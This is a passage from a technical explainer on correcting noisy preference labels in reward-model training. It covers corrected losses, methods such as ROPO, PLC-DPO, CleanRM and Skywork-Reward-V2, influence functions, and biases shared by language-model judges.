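Averaging ten models removes random errors caused by training order but leaves the errors that all ten share. If the errors in their margins had a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten models would reduce error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent ones. Zhang, Jing and colleagues found that combining two reward models, each already trained separately on all the wrong labels, raised RewardBench accuracy from 66.5% to 68.8%, much less than the gain from their collaborative method.

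### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If the noise is uniform and its rate e is known, a team can correct for it without identifying any wrong labels. The correction replaces the usual loss with one that has the right average value once flips are taken into account. Write L(m) for the Bradley-Terry loss at margin m, and C(m) for the corrected loss we want. A recorded label is right with probability 1 − e and flipped with probability e, so C has to satisfy

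(1 − e)C(m) + eC(−m) = L(m),

(1 − e)C(−m) + eC(m) = L(−m).

The second equation covers a pair whose true label is the other way round. Multiplying the first by 1 − e and the second by e, and then subtracting, removes C(−m) and leaves

C(m) = [(1 − e)L(m) − eL(−m)] / (1 − 2e).

Chowdhury and colleagues use this loss to train language models with DPO. They take the loss for the recorded label, subtract some of the loss for the opposite label, and scale up the result.

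For the yellow leaves pair with 20% noise, a margin of 3 gives a corrected loss of −0.95 when the recorded label is right and 4.05 when it is wrong. The average is 0.8 × (−0.95) + 0.2 × 4.05 = 0.05, which equals the loss for a margin of 3 with clean labels. The ordinary loss averages 0.65 with the same noise.

The average stays correct at any noise rate below one half, but individual losses become more extreme as the noise rate rises. The two possible values differ by m/(1 − 2e), so their variance is m²e(1 − e)/(1 − 2e)², which grows without limit as e approaches 0.5. The table uses a margin of 3.

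| Noise rate e | Loss if the label is right | Loss if the label is wrong | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.33 | 3.42 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 20% | −0.95 | 4.05 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 30% | −2.20 | 5.30 | 0.05 | 3.4 |
| 40% | −5.95 | 9.05 | 0.05 | 7.3 |
| 45% | −13.45 | 16.55 | 0.05 | 14.9 |

The correction restores the size of the margins but not the information lost to flipped labels, so estimating the average loss to the same precision takes about 56 times as many labels at 45% noise as at 20%.

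A network could also still memorise wrong labels. The corrected loss falls without limit as the margin in favour of the recorded label grows, whether or not that label is right. A network that can treat each pair separately could therefore keep lowering its training loss by widening its margins on wrong labels too.

Experiments have had mixed results. Zhang, Jing and colleagues found that with 20% of labels flipped, reward models trained with this loss averaged 70.0% across the test sets, against 67.8% for the ordinary loss. With 40% flipped, they averaged 62.3%, slightly below the ordinary loss's 62.8%, as expected from the growing variance. But when the *ROPO* team trained Mistral-7B directly on UltraFeedback, the corrected loss did worse than ordinary DPO with no added flips or with 20% of labels flipped, and slightly better with 40% flipped.

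The assumed noise rate also has to be accurate. Suppose 90% of careful judges prefer answer A and 20% of labels are flipped, so that 74% of the labels favour A. If a team assumes 10% noise, it will estimate the preference at 80% instead of 90%. If it assumes 30%, the estimate will be 110%, which no finite margin can represent, so training will keep widening the margin. Checking a random sample of pairs gives a usable estimate of the noise rate, and Zhang, Jing and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger language model relabel 5% of the data.

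But correcting for the average noise rate can make a model worse when noise varies between topics, even if that average is accurate. In the earlier example, 16% of all labels were wrong, but on drug questions the figure was 70%. With the ordinary loss, a model would learn that the correct drug answer wins 30% of the time. Correcting for 16% noise lowers this to (0.30 − 0.16)/0.68, or 21%, so the model would favour the false answer more strongly than it would without the correction. Using the drug questions' own rate would give (0.30 − 0.70)/(−0.40), or 100%, which is the correct value.

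### Estimating noise pair by pair

The team cannot work out from the labels alone what fraction of the labels on drug questions are wrong. Suppose 30% of the labels favour answer A over answer B. If every careful judge would prefer A, 70% of the labels are wrong. If 30% of careful judges would prefer A, none of the labels are wrong. If every careful judge would prefer B, 30% are wrong. All three cases produce the same labels, so collecting more won't help the team tell them apart. The team needs an independent way to judge which answer is better, but the reward model was supposed to learn that from the labels.

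Four recent methods estimate noise for individual pairs or answers. Three of them train a language model directly. In place of a reward score, they score each answer by how much more likely the model is to write it than a fixed reference model is. The margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

| Method | What it trains | Where its idea of the better answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
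| *ROPO* (2024) | Language model | The model's own margins |
| *When Human Preferences Flip* (December 2025) | Language model | The model's own margins, with features of each pair |
| *PLC-DPO* (August 2026) | Language model | The model's own margins, compared with those of other pairs |
| *CleanRM* (October 2026) | Reward model for single answers | A small set of clean labels |

*ROPO* adds a second term to the usual loss, equal to the probability t that the model gives to the recorded label being wrong. Reversing the label changes t to 1 − t, so if labels are flipped uniformly at rate e, the term's expected value is (1 − e)t + e(1 − t) = e + (1 − 2e)t. The same model minimises this value for any e below one half, so the team doesn't need to know the noise rate. On its own, the term would push the model towards complete certainty about every pair, even a close one, so ROPO keeps some of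 the ordinary loss.

The combined loss gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. With the settings used in the experiments, a pair with a margin of −3 has a training weight of 0.39 and an evenly scored pair has a weight of 1.0. Under the ordinary loss, the weights are 0.95 and 0.50 respectively. The lower weight reduces the effect of wrong labels, but it also reduces the effect of correct labels that would fix the model's mistakes.

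ROPO also removes the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and repeats the process. In one test with deliberately flipped labels, 60% of the removed pairs were flipped, compared with 34% when using the ordinary loss to select pairs. For each discarded prompt, the method then samples new answers from the model and creates a pair that labels an original answer as better than a new one. This label is also a guess, and it is wrong whenever the new answer is better.

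The ROPO paper's figures for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback suggest that the new loss helped more than filtering, which the paper describes as the most effective part of the method. With 40% of labels flipped, the new loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering raised it to 88.1%, and the new pairs lowered it slightly to 87.7%.

*When Human Preferences Flip* treats a label as the result of two steps. The annotator first forms a preference that follows the Bradley-Terry model, and outside factors then flip it with a probability that depends on features of the pair. The method alternates between estimating those probabilities and training the language model. It uses the same rule to calculate the flip probability for every pair, which leaves fewer possible explanations of the labels, but the rule is an assumption. If labels favour long answers, we cannot tell from the data whether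 annotators are biased or long answers are better.

*PLC-DPO* divides each pair's weight between three possibilities: the label is right, it is reversed, or the answers are too close to call. It calculates z, the number of standard deviations the pair's margin is above or below a running average. A high z shifts weight towards keeping the label, a low z towards reversing it, and a value near zero towards a tie. If the three possibilities start with equal weight and the scaling constants are 1, a pair with z = −2 gets 96% of its weight on reversal. The method then trains on a mixture of the ordinary loss, the loss for the reversed label and a loss that discourages large margins.

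This could easily become circular, because the model decides which labels to reverse and then learns from the result. PLC-DPO therefore uses only the ordinary loss at first, introduces corrections gradually, and applies them less when the three weights are similar. Without the initial period and the reduction for similar weights, a small Qwen model's average win rate against ordinary DPO fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, worse than making no corrections.

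The researchers tested for self-confirmation by flipping 20% of the labels. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher reversal weight than a randomly chosen unflipped pair 73.1% of the time. This measure, called AUROC, would be 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect detection. Lengthening the initial period from 7% to 30% of training hardly changed the AUROC, which was then 73.4%. On 8,000 pairs without added flips, the reversal weight also predicted disagreement between the label and an independent reward model, with an AUROC of 77.9%.

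These checks show that the corrections are better than chance and do not depend heavily on early mistakes, but not that most of them are right. The average reversal weight was 0.473 on flipped pairs and 0.197 on the others, but the others were four times as numerous, so they received about 62% of the total weight. Some of their labels were probably wrong to begin with, but most probably were not. The independent reward model comes from the same Skywork series as the judge used for most of the win rates, so its agreement is not fully separate evidence. Planted flips also cannot test for a bias that the labels and the language model share, and the researchers acknowledge that margins may mislead when the model and its fixed reference share systematic errors.

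The PLC-DPO tests also show that a method can do worse than ordinary DPO when it treats good labels as wrong. On Nectar-60k, a fairly clean collection, ROPO won only 25.9% of comparisons with ordinary DPO trained on the same data. After the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, it won 69.3%. PLC-DPO won 50.0% with the original labels and 72.3% after the flips, so it did no harm on average when the labels were good. A team that doesn't know its noise rate would be safer with a method that behaves like PLC-DPO.

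*CleanRM* gets its idea of the truth from outside the noisy data. It learns from ratings of single answers, such as likes, and estimates two rates for each answer: the chance that a good answer was marked bad, μ, and the chance that a bad one was marked good, ν. Training has three steps:

1. A small network predicts μ and ν for each answer. If the recorded rating r is 1 for good and 0 for bad, the corrected rating is (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).
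2. The method matches the noisy answers to clean ones at the lowest total cost, where the cost of a match is the difference between the two ratings plus the distance between the two answers in a language model's representation. It adjusts the network to reduce this cost, so that similar answers end up with similar ratings.
3. The reward model trains with a corrected loss that uses each answer's own μ and ν. If both equal e for every answer, this is the formula derived above.

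The researchers kept 5% of each data set clean and added noise to the rest at rates that varied between answers. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Co-teaching (two models exchange low-loss examples) | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
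| One noise rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best method without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating separate rates helped much more than estimating a single rate, and exchanging low-loss examples helped little when the noise depended on the answer. The best method without clean labels came fairly close to CleanRM, possibly because every method started from a public reward model that had already learned from other preference data. Even the methods without clean labels therefore had some outside information about which answers are good, so this result doesn't show that labels alone are enough. The added noise also followed another reward model's predictions, which may make it easier to estimate than real annotators' errors.

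On UltraFeedback, CleanRM got most of the benefit from the first 60% of the clean set, or about 3% of the data. However, its loss applies to single ratings, and the researchers leave extending it to preference pairs for future work.

A clean set can correct errors only on the kinds of answer it contains, and a random one may include very few answers on a rare topic. A team that suspects wrong labels on a particular topic should therefore check extra answers on that topic.

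## Bringing in judgements from outside the loop

CleanRM gets outside judgement from a small set of clean labels. Two larger systems use outside judges throughout the cleaning. Each trains a reward model, uses it to find doubtful labels, has the judges recheck those pairs, and retrains on the result. In Skywork-Reward-V2 (July 2025), the judges are people and a panel of large language models. In DT2IT-MRM (April 2026), they are language models that can read images.

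### Asking a third judge about disputed pairs

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with 25% noise, a filter with 70% accuracy disagrees with 400 labels. Agreement filtering drops those pairs. Suppose the team instead relabels them with another judge that is right on 80% of pairs and errs independently.

| | 700 pairs the filter judges correctly | 300 pairs the filter judges wrongly |
|---|---|---|
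| Agreement filtering | 525 right labels, 0 wrong | 0 right labels, 75 wrong |
| A third judge decides the disputed pairs | 665 right labels, 35 wrong | 180 right labels, 120 wrong |

The share of correct labels is now 84.5%, slightly below the 87.5% from agreement filtering. But most labels are correct again on the 300 pairs that the filter misjudges, so a new model trained on enough pairs of this kind could learn the correct preference. After agreement filtering, it could only learn the filter's mistake.

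The third judge receives 225 of those 300 pairs. It must get more than 150 (two thirds) of them right, because the other 75 have wrong labels that the filter accepted. In general, at noise rate e, the judge must be right on more than 1/(2(1 − e)) of the pairs it receives that the filter gets wrong. That threshold is 56% at 10% noise, 67% at 25% and 83% at 40%.

A judge's overall accuracy can therefore be misleading. It matters most that the judge has information the filter lacks. A judge that is right on 80% of all pairs but shares most of the filter's mistakes might get only 40% of these 225 pairs right, and wrong labels would then outnumber right ones by 210 to 90. A judge that is only as accurate as the filter, at 70%, would just pass if its errors were independent of the filter's.

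The filter still saves money, because the judge has to look at 400 pairs instead of 1,000.

### Eight rounds of checking in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues took their 40 million pairs from more than 40 public collections. They set aside the pairs that people had originally labelled, along with some others, for careful work, and left the rest for automatic cleaning. They started from a seed set, an earlier curated collection of 80,000 pairs.

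Language models first record each pair's task type, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good answer needs, and how to judge this particular case. Human annotators then check some of the pairs under a strict protocol. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They may consult leading language models but must make the final decision themselves. The pairs they check form the "gold" set, which is a checked set in the sense used here. Pairs labelled by language models form the "silver" set.

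Each of the eight rounds has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the silver set with the Bradley-Terry loss, and keep the version that is most accurate on the gold set.
2. For each gold pair, find similar pairs in the unchecked pool, taking more of them if the reward model got the gold pair wrong or was unsure of it.
3. Have a group of strong language models label the new pairs. Their instructions include similar gold pairs with the labels people gave them. Each model votes several times, and the team then combines the votes across models.
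4. Add these labels to the silver set and any newly checked pairs to the gold set.

If the reward model scores the worse answer in a gold pair above the better one, step 2 retrieves eight similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieves 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, where p is the probability the model gives to the better answer. For example, it retrieves four pairs when p = 0.6 and one when p = 0.95.

If the gold set contains a question about drug interactions and the reward model prefers the confident false answer, the procedure looks for more drug questions, and the language models label them with the checked example in view. Without such a question in the gold set, nothing directs the search towards drug questions, and the mistake can persist through all eight rounds. The annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide, so the gold set probably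 helps less with matters of taste.

The eight rounds produced roughly a million pairs. Liu and colleagues then trained a separate "gold" reward model on only the pairs people had checked, and used it alongside the best reward model from the eight rounds to clean tens of millions more. They kept an original label only if it matched the preference of the gold model and of either the best model or the language-model judges. The judges, again shown gold examples, were used only when the best model disagreed with the label. About 26 million pairs went into the final training set.

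In the example, the third judge checks only the pairs on which the label and the filter disagree. The gold model also checks the 600 pairs on which they agree, 75 of which have wrong labels. If it were right on 80% of pairs and its errors were independent, it would keep 15 of these wrong labels and 420 of the 525 right ones. The share of right labels among the pairs kept would then be 96.6%, up from 87.5%.

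### What the people added

Liu and colleagues tested the method on an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. They also ran a version without human guidance, in which they kept the labels that matched the best reward model's preferences and had language models judge the rest without gold examples. "Flips" in the table means that they also reversed the labels of rejected pairs and added those pairs to the training data. The scores are averages over several public benchmarks.

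| Stage | No cleaning | Without people | Without people, with flips | With people | With people and flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed set | 70.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Round 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Round 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

After eight rounds, cleaning without people added 2.0 points, human guidance added another 4.8, and flips added 4.0 more. Before flips, the gain from human guidance grew from 2.5 points after the first round to 4.8 after the eighth.

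When people guided the cleaning, flipping labels raised the score at every stage, by 2.0 to 5.2 points. Without people, it lowered the score at seven of the nine stages. This fits the earlier condition that flipping helps only when more than half of the disputed labels are wrong. Human guidance apparently ensured that most of the rejected labels were wrong.

The version without people used the same pairs as the main system, which had selected them based on errors on the gold set. This version therefore still benefited indirectly from human checking, and a system with no human help at all might have done worse.

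More data did not make up for the lack of cleaning. When Liu and colleagues added another 12 million uncurated pairs after the eight rounds, the resulting model was no better than the seed model. With cleaned data, the same stage brought the largest improvement.

They tested the labelling methods more closely, but only in the first round, because each round builds on the one before and repeating all eight would have taken too long. Labelling by language models alone improved the score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, and human checking improved it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar gold pairs improved the score by 0.9 points more than having them label without examples.

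The benefit of human checking depended heavily on how people did it. The same annotators worked under three sets of conditions, starting from a seed model that scored 71.0:

| What the annotators had | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, with the description of the pair | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The annotators labelled a different group of pairs under each condition. Reward models trained on the three groups had already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain from annotators who saw only a prompt and two answers may just reflect differences between the groups. Annotators with so little information are in much the same position as the crowdworkers whose mistakes the team wants to correct. Most of the improvement came when annotators could look things up.

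Liu and colleagues also measured how often different kinds of judge reproduced the gold labels. Unaided people matched 81% of the labels on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Language models alone matched 75% and 63%, and language models shown similar gold pairs matched 93% and 84%. However, those pairs came from the same gold set, so some of the agreement may reflect these annotators' habits rather than better judgement.

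### Checking the automatic stage

A filter trained on the gold set could still impose its biases on tens of millions of pairs. Liu and colleagues also included their own filters in the human check of public reward models described earlier.

| Filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier public reward models together | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the eight rounds | 78% | 79% |
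| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best model and gold model together | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two earlier public models was no better than using the larger one alone. Both belong to the same Skywork series, so they probably share many mistakes. The gold model did much better, although it was trained on far fewer pairs than the team was cleaning. Adding the best model to it gained another two points on kept labels and four on flipped ones.

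Agreement of 92% is high, given how often people disagree about preferences. If annotators made mistakes on a fifth of the pairs, independently of the filter, they could agree with it at most 80% of the time. The annotators here must have made fewer mistakes or shared some of the gold model's mistakes. The sample may also have contained mostly clear pairs. If these annotators followed the same protocol as those who built the gold set, the test mainly measured how well the gold model had learned that protocol. Liu and colleagues do not describe the annotators or say how many pairs they checked.

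The final models provide separate evidence. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven public benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. Adding flipped pairs from the 14 million discarded ones raised the average to 88.6. The base model also mattered, since a Qwen model of the same size trained on the same 26 million pairs averaged only 79.3.

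Liu and colleagues then used the reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning. A Llama model that scored 33.2 on a set of chat benchmarks before this training improved to 40.9 with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, but only to 34.4 with an older 27-billion-parameter one. So the gains extended beyond tests in which a model chooses between two given answers.

### Where the new accuracy came from

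This improvement did not come from the weak reward model alone. Liu and colleagues combined the language models they had used as judges into a single panel and tested it on the same seven benchmarks. The panel averaged 86.0, almost the same as the reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. With the flipped pairs, the reward model did better than the panel overall, mostly on tests of subjective preference. The panel stayed ahead on two benchmarks of objective correctness, by 89.6 to 87.2 and 87.8 to 83.4.

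We can therefore think of Skywork-Reward-V2 as a way of transferring the judgement of people and very large models into a small reward model. The team used its own reward models mostly to choose where to apply that judgement. Liu and colleagues later presented the work at ICLR 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

Later research also shows how a missing kind of question can limit such a model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examines replies from assistants that store facts about a user. The researchers tested the published Llama model on 291 comparisons in which people had clearly preferred one reply. The model agreed with them on 52.9%, while always choosing the reply that didn't use the stored facts would have matched their choices on 55.0%. Those two figures are indistinguishable with so few comparisons, but the model was clearly biased towards replies that used the facts, choosing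 them 81.1% of the time, compared with 45.0% for people. When the researchers removed the facts from the model's input, it chose those replies only 19.6% of the time.

This result is consistent with the benchmark scores. The model had no special training for this task, and most public preference pairs presumably contain no stored facts about a user. But a gold set can reveal this kind of bias only if it includes pairs with such facts.

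### How DT2IT-MRM starts and repeats

Zhang and colleagues also brought in outside information before cleaning the data. Of their 470,000 starting pairs, 133,000 came from existing human judgements of which image better fits a description. For the other 337,000, they collected image questions with existing reference answers. One model wrote several answers to each question, so that differences in style between models would not reveal which answer was better. GPT-5.2, a large proprietary model, then used the reference answer to score these answers, once side by side and once individually. They kept a pair only if both methods ranked the two answers in the same order.

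The reference answers seem to have helped. A reward model trained on those 337,000 pairs scored 78.7% on the three benchmarks combined, while GPT-5.2 itself scored 74.1% as a judge. Earlier experiments showed that a student can outperform its teacher for other reasons, but here the teacher also had the reference answers while labelling, which it would not normally have in a test.

To clean a public data set, Zhang and colleagues take three steps:

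1. Several reward models vote on each pair, using the measure of preference strength from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. Among pairs with negative strength, where the models tend to contradict the label, the team reverses the labels of the most negative half.
2. The team's own reward model compares the two answers. If it agrees with the label, the pair stays.
3. If it disagrees, several language models that can read images compare the answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. The majority decides the label, and the team discards the pair if the vote is tied.

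Each round applies these steps twice. The team first cleans new public data with the reward model from the previous round, adds the result to the existing training data, and trains a new reward model on the combined set. The team then uses the new model to check the whole set again, skipping the vote on preference strength, and trains once more. The second check lets the team correct mistakes that an earlier, weaker model missed. But the new model has just been trained on the labels it is checking, so it may have memorised some of the wrong ones. Training on each pair only once reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

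### How much the rounds improved the model

Zhang and colleagues report a five-point improvement in accuracy over training on the uncurated data. The table lists the results and the number of test pairs for each of the three benchmarks.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench (1,247) | Multimodal RewardBench (4,711) | MM-RLHF-RewardBench (170) | All test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data | 470,000 | 79.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% | 79.4% |
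| Starting data and five uncurated sets | 942,000 | 77.9% | 74.2% | 92.9% | 75.5% |
| After round 1 | 869,000 | 82.1% | 79.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| After round 2 | 929,000 | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% | 80.5% |

The five-point improvement is the difference between 75.5% and 80.5%. A team that already had the starting data could have left out the public sets and scored 79.4%, so for that team the gain was 1.1 points. Most of the improvement came from avoiding the damage that the uncurated data did.

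Nearly all of the 1.1-point gain comes from VL-RewardBench, where the final model judged about 55 more pairs correctly than the starting model. Its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, which supplies more than three quarters of the test pairs, did not change. The gain on VL-RewardBench is probably too large to be chance, but it is not a general improvement.

The conclusion also depends on how we average. If each benchmark counts equally, the four rows score 81.0%, 81.7%, 81.3% and 84.1%. By that measure, the uncurated data helped slightly, and the first round of cleaning did slightly worse than no cleaning. But this average gives a third of the weight to a benchmark with only 170 pairs, so a few verdicts can change the order of the rows.

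The second round is especially hard to interpret because it added new data. The team cleaned three public sets in the first round and two more in the second, including MM-RLHF, which was ranked by people and shares its origin with MM-RLHF-RewardBench. A model trained on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs alone scored 94.7% on that benchmark, compared with 77.1% for a model trained on the same number of the team's own pairs. The rise from 82.4% to 89.4% in the second round may therefore come from training on similar data instead of from better labels.

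Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on all five sets after a single round of cleaning with the starting reward model. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether repeating the process helped. They also did not test the method without the outside judges, so we do not know how much the third step contributed.

Their results fit the idea that disputed pairs are worth keeping. The final data set was only 13,000 pairs smaller than the uncurated one, so nearly all of the public pairs were kept with their original label or a new one, yet the damage to accuracy disappeared. In the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 without people, which also combined a reward model with language-model judges, cleaning similarly gave a modest gain over uncurated data. The gains were much larger when people were involved.

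The third step has a weakness. Zhang and colleagues distrust judges that cannot answer the question themselves, so they gave GPT-5.2 reference answers for the starting data. They don't describe giving reference answers to the judges of disputed pairs, even though these pairs are probably harder than average.

### Tracing harmful labels from a checked set

A team can also use a checked set to estimate how each training label affects the reward model, without asking a judge about that label. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a checked pair would change if a training pair had slightly more weight in training. A training pair is harmful if giving it more weight would raise the loss on the checked pairs.

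For a training pair i and a checked pair j, the influence is

influence = −g(j) · H⁻¹ g(i).

Here g is the gradient, which lists how the loss on a pair changes with each of the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for the other training data, because one more pair changes the parameters little in a direction that many pairs already determine. A positive result means the training pair is harmful.

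Suppose a very simple reward model scores answers by quality and length, and so far gives both a weight of zero. In one training pair, the chosen answer is 0.5 units worse than the rejected answer but 2 units longer. In a checked pair, the better answer is 1 unit better and 1 unit shorter. Multiplying the two pairs' differences in quality, doing the same for length, and adding the results gives (−0.5 × 1) + (2 × −1) = −2.5. If we ignore H, the influence is proportional to this sum with the sign reversed, so it is positive and the training pair is harmful. Learning from it teaches the model to favour longer answers, but the better answer in the checked pair is the shorter one.

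This method can catch a bad label even when the reward model agrees with it. A filter that already prefers long answers would accept the training pair, but that pair's influence on the checked pair would still be harmful.

However, the result depends on the checked set. If the better answer in the checked pair were 1 unit longer instead of shorter, the sum would be +1.5 and the same training pair would look helpful. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) recommends using this dependence deliberately. A checked set that favours concise answers can expose length-biased labels, and one labelled by experts can show which training labels fit the experts' approach.

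In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (July 2025), Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tried the method on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, calculated each training pair's average influence on 100 validation pairs, removed the most harmful training pairs, and trained again. To keep the calculation manageable, they trained and analysed only a small set of added weights, about 0.12% of the model's parameters.

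Removing 10% of the pairs gave the best result, raising accuracy by 1.5%, but this gain was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. Removing 15% gave about the same accuracy as training on everything. A version that ignores H takes less computation. It was about as good as random removal at finding harmful pairs, but better at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs that it ranked as most helpful reduced accuracy to chance.

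This was a hard test for the method. The validation pairs were a random sample with ordinary crowdworkers' labels, so some of the labels used as the standard were probably wrong. The researchers also left out the original posts to save computing power, so the reward model could not check whether a summary was accurate. Without the posts, many correct labels would look arbitrary. The experiment does not show how well influence functions would work with carefully checked labels and complete prompts.

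Influence functions can also help a team decide which labels people should check. Koh and Liang tested this on a simple spam classifier in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They randomly flipped the labels of 10% of the training emails and simulated a person inspecting them in different orders. Because they assumed that no separate test set was available, they ranked each email by its influence on itself, which approximates how badly the classifier would do on that email if it had never trained on it. This repaired the data after fewer inspections than checking emails at random or starting with those that had the highest loss. Ranking by loss can miss a wrong label that a network has memorised, because the loss on that example is low even though the network would do badly on it without that label. Real preference errors may be harder to find than random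 flips in a small model's training data.

### The cost of outside judgement

Careful checking takes time. For Skywork-Reward-V2, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, or about 80,000 to 120,000 pairs in total. At Liu and colleagues' estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, those labels would have cost about $8,000 to $80,000. The full cost was probably higher, because some of the authors also labelled pairs without pay, but still far less than the cost of having people check all 40 million pairs.

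They suggest that about 100,000 carefully chosen gold pairs are enough to train strong reward models for cleaning. For a team with a budget of $50,000, they propose checking 50,000 pairs at $0.50 each, having language models label 500,000 at $0.05, and automatically cleaning several million more at $0.01. But the first two items use the whole budget, and cleaning three million pairs would cost another $30,000. To stay within budget, the team would have to check fewer pairs or clean less data.

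The language-model judges are another expense. By the end of the project, Liu and colleagues were using some of the strongest models then available, several of them proprietary and able to search the web, but could not afford to run the newest reasoning models on everything. A reward model can reduce this cost by choosing which pairs to send to a judge. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) creates new preference data this way, with a reward model in the loop helping to select the pairs and a 235-billion-parameter language model labelling them.

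Some teams have a strong judge but use it only to discard data. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) used a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge pairs from four public collections, and dropped every pair where the model's preference contradicted the label. Even with a strong judge, this agreement filtering removes every label that could correct the judge's mistakes. The data included human labels with explanations by professional annotators, and these labels may be right in some cases where the model is wrong.

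### Errors that outside judges share

Adding more language-model judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), three more models re-labelled 2,400 answers to legal questions. When the researchers rebuilt their preference pairs from the new labels, 91.7% kept the same direction and 1.2% reversed. This suggests that the choice of judge made little difference, but the labels could still be wrong, because all four models could make the same mistakes, as the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* often did.

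*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) compares language models' judgements of grammar corrections with those of four human annotators, who judged 50 pairs on which three models had agreed and 50 on which they had split two to one. The annotators agreed more with each other, and with the models, on the unanimous pairs. Unanimity is therefore a useful sign, though partly because it selects easier comparisons. Selecting unanimous pairs may also leave a shared preference in place. In pairs where only one answer rewrote the sentence, the annotators chose the rewrite 83.3% of the time when they reached a consensus, and the language models chose it 66.7% of the time. Those percentages appear to rest on only 12 pairs, so they are weak evidence at most.

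Language models' preferences can differ from people's in consistent ways. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compares the two on long answers with citations. Depending on the data, the models' preferences reflected superficial features such as the length of an answer or the year of a cited source, and the models treated inconsistent citations differently than people did. The researchers suggest letting the models open the cited documents, as a person could. Like the search engines in Liu and colleagues' protocol, this gives the judge new evidence about the answer instead of another opinion based on the same text.

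Length is the most worrying example, because a reward model trained on ordinary preference data has probably learned the same bias. Suppose both the reward model and the outside judges favour long answers. When a pair is correctly labelled in favour of the short answer, the reward model flags the label as an error and the judges reverse it. The pair then returns to the training data with a wrong label that appears to have passed an independent check, which does more harm than dropping the pair would have.

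A team can test for this before it pays for re-labelling. Among 500 checked pairs, a filter with 70% accuracy gets about 150 wrong. The team can have the proposed judge label only those 150. If it gets 80% of them right, the margin of error is about six points, so the judge is very likely above the two thirds needed at 25% noise. If it gets only half right, its verdicts on disputed pairs would leave the filter's mistakes in the majority, however well it scores on a public benchmark. The team should separately count the pairs in which the better answer is shorter.
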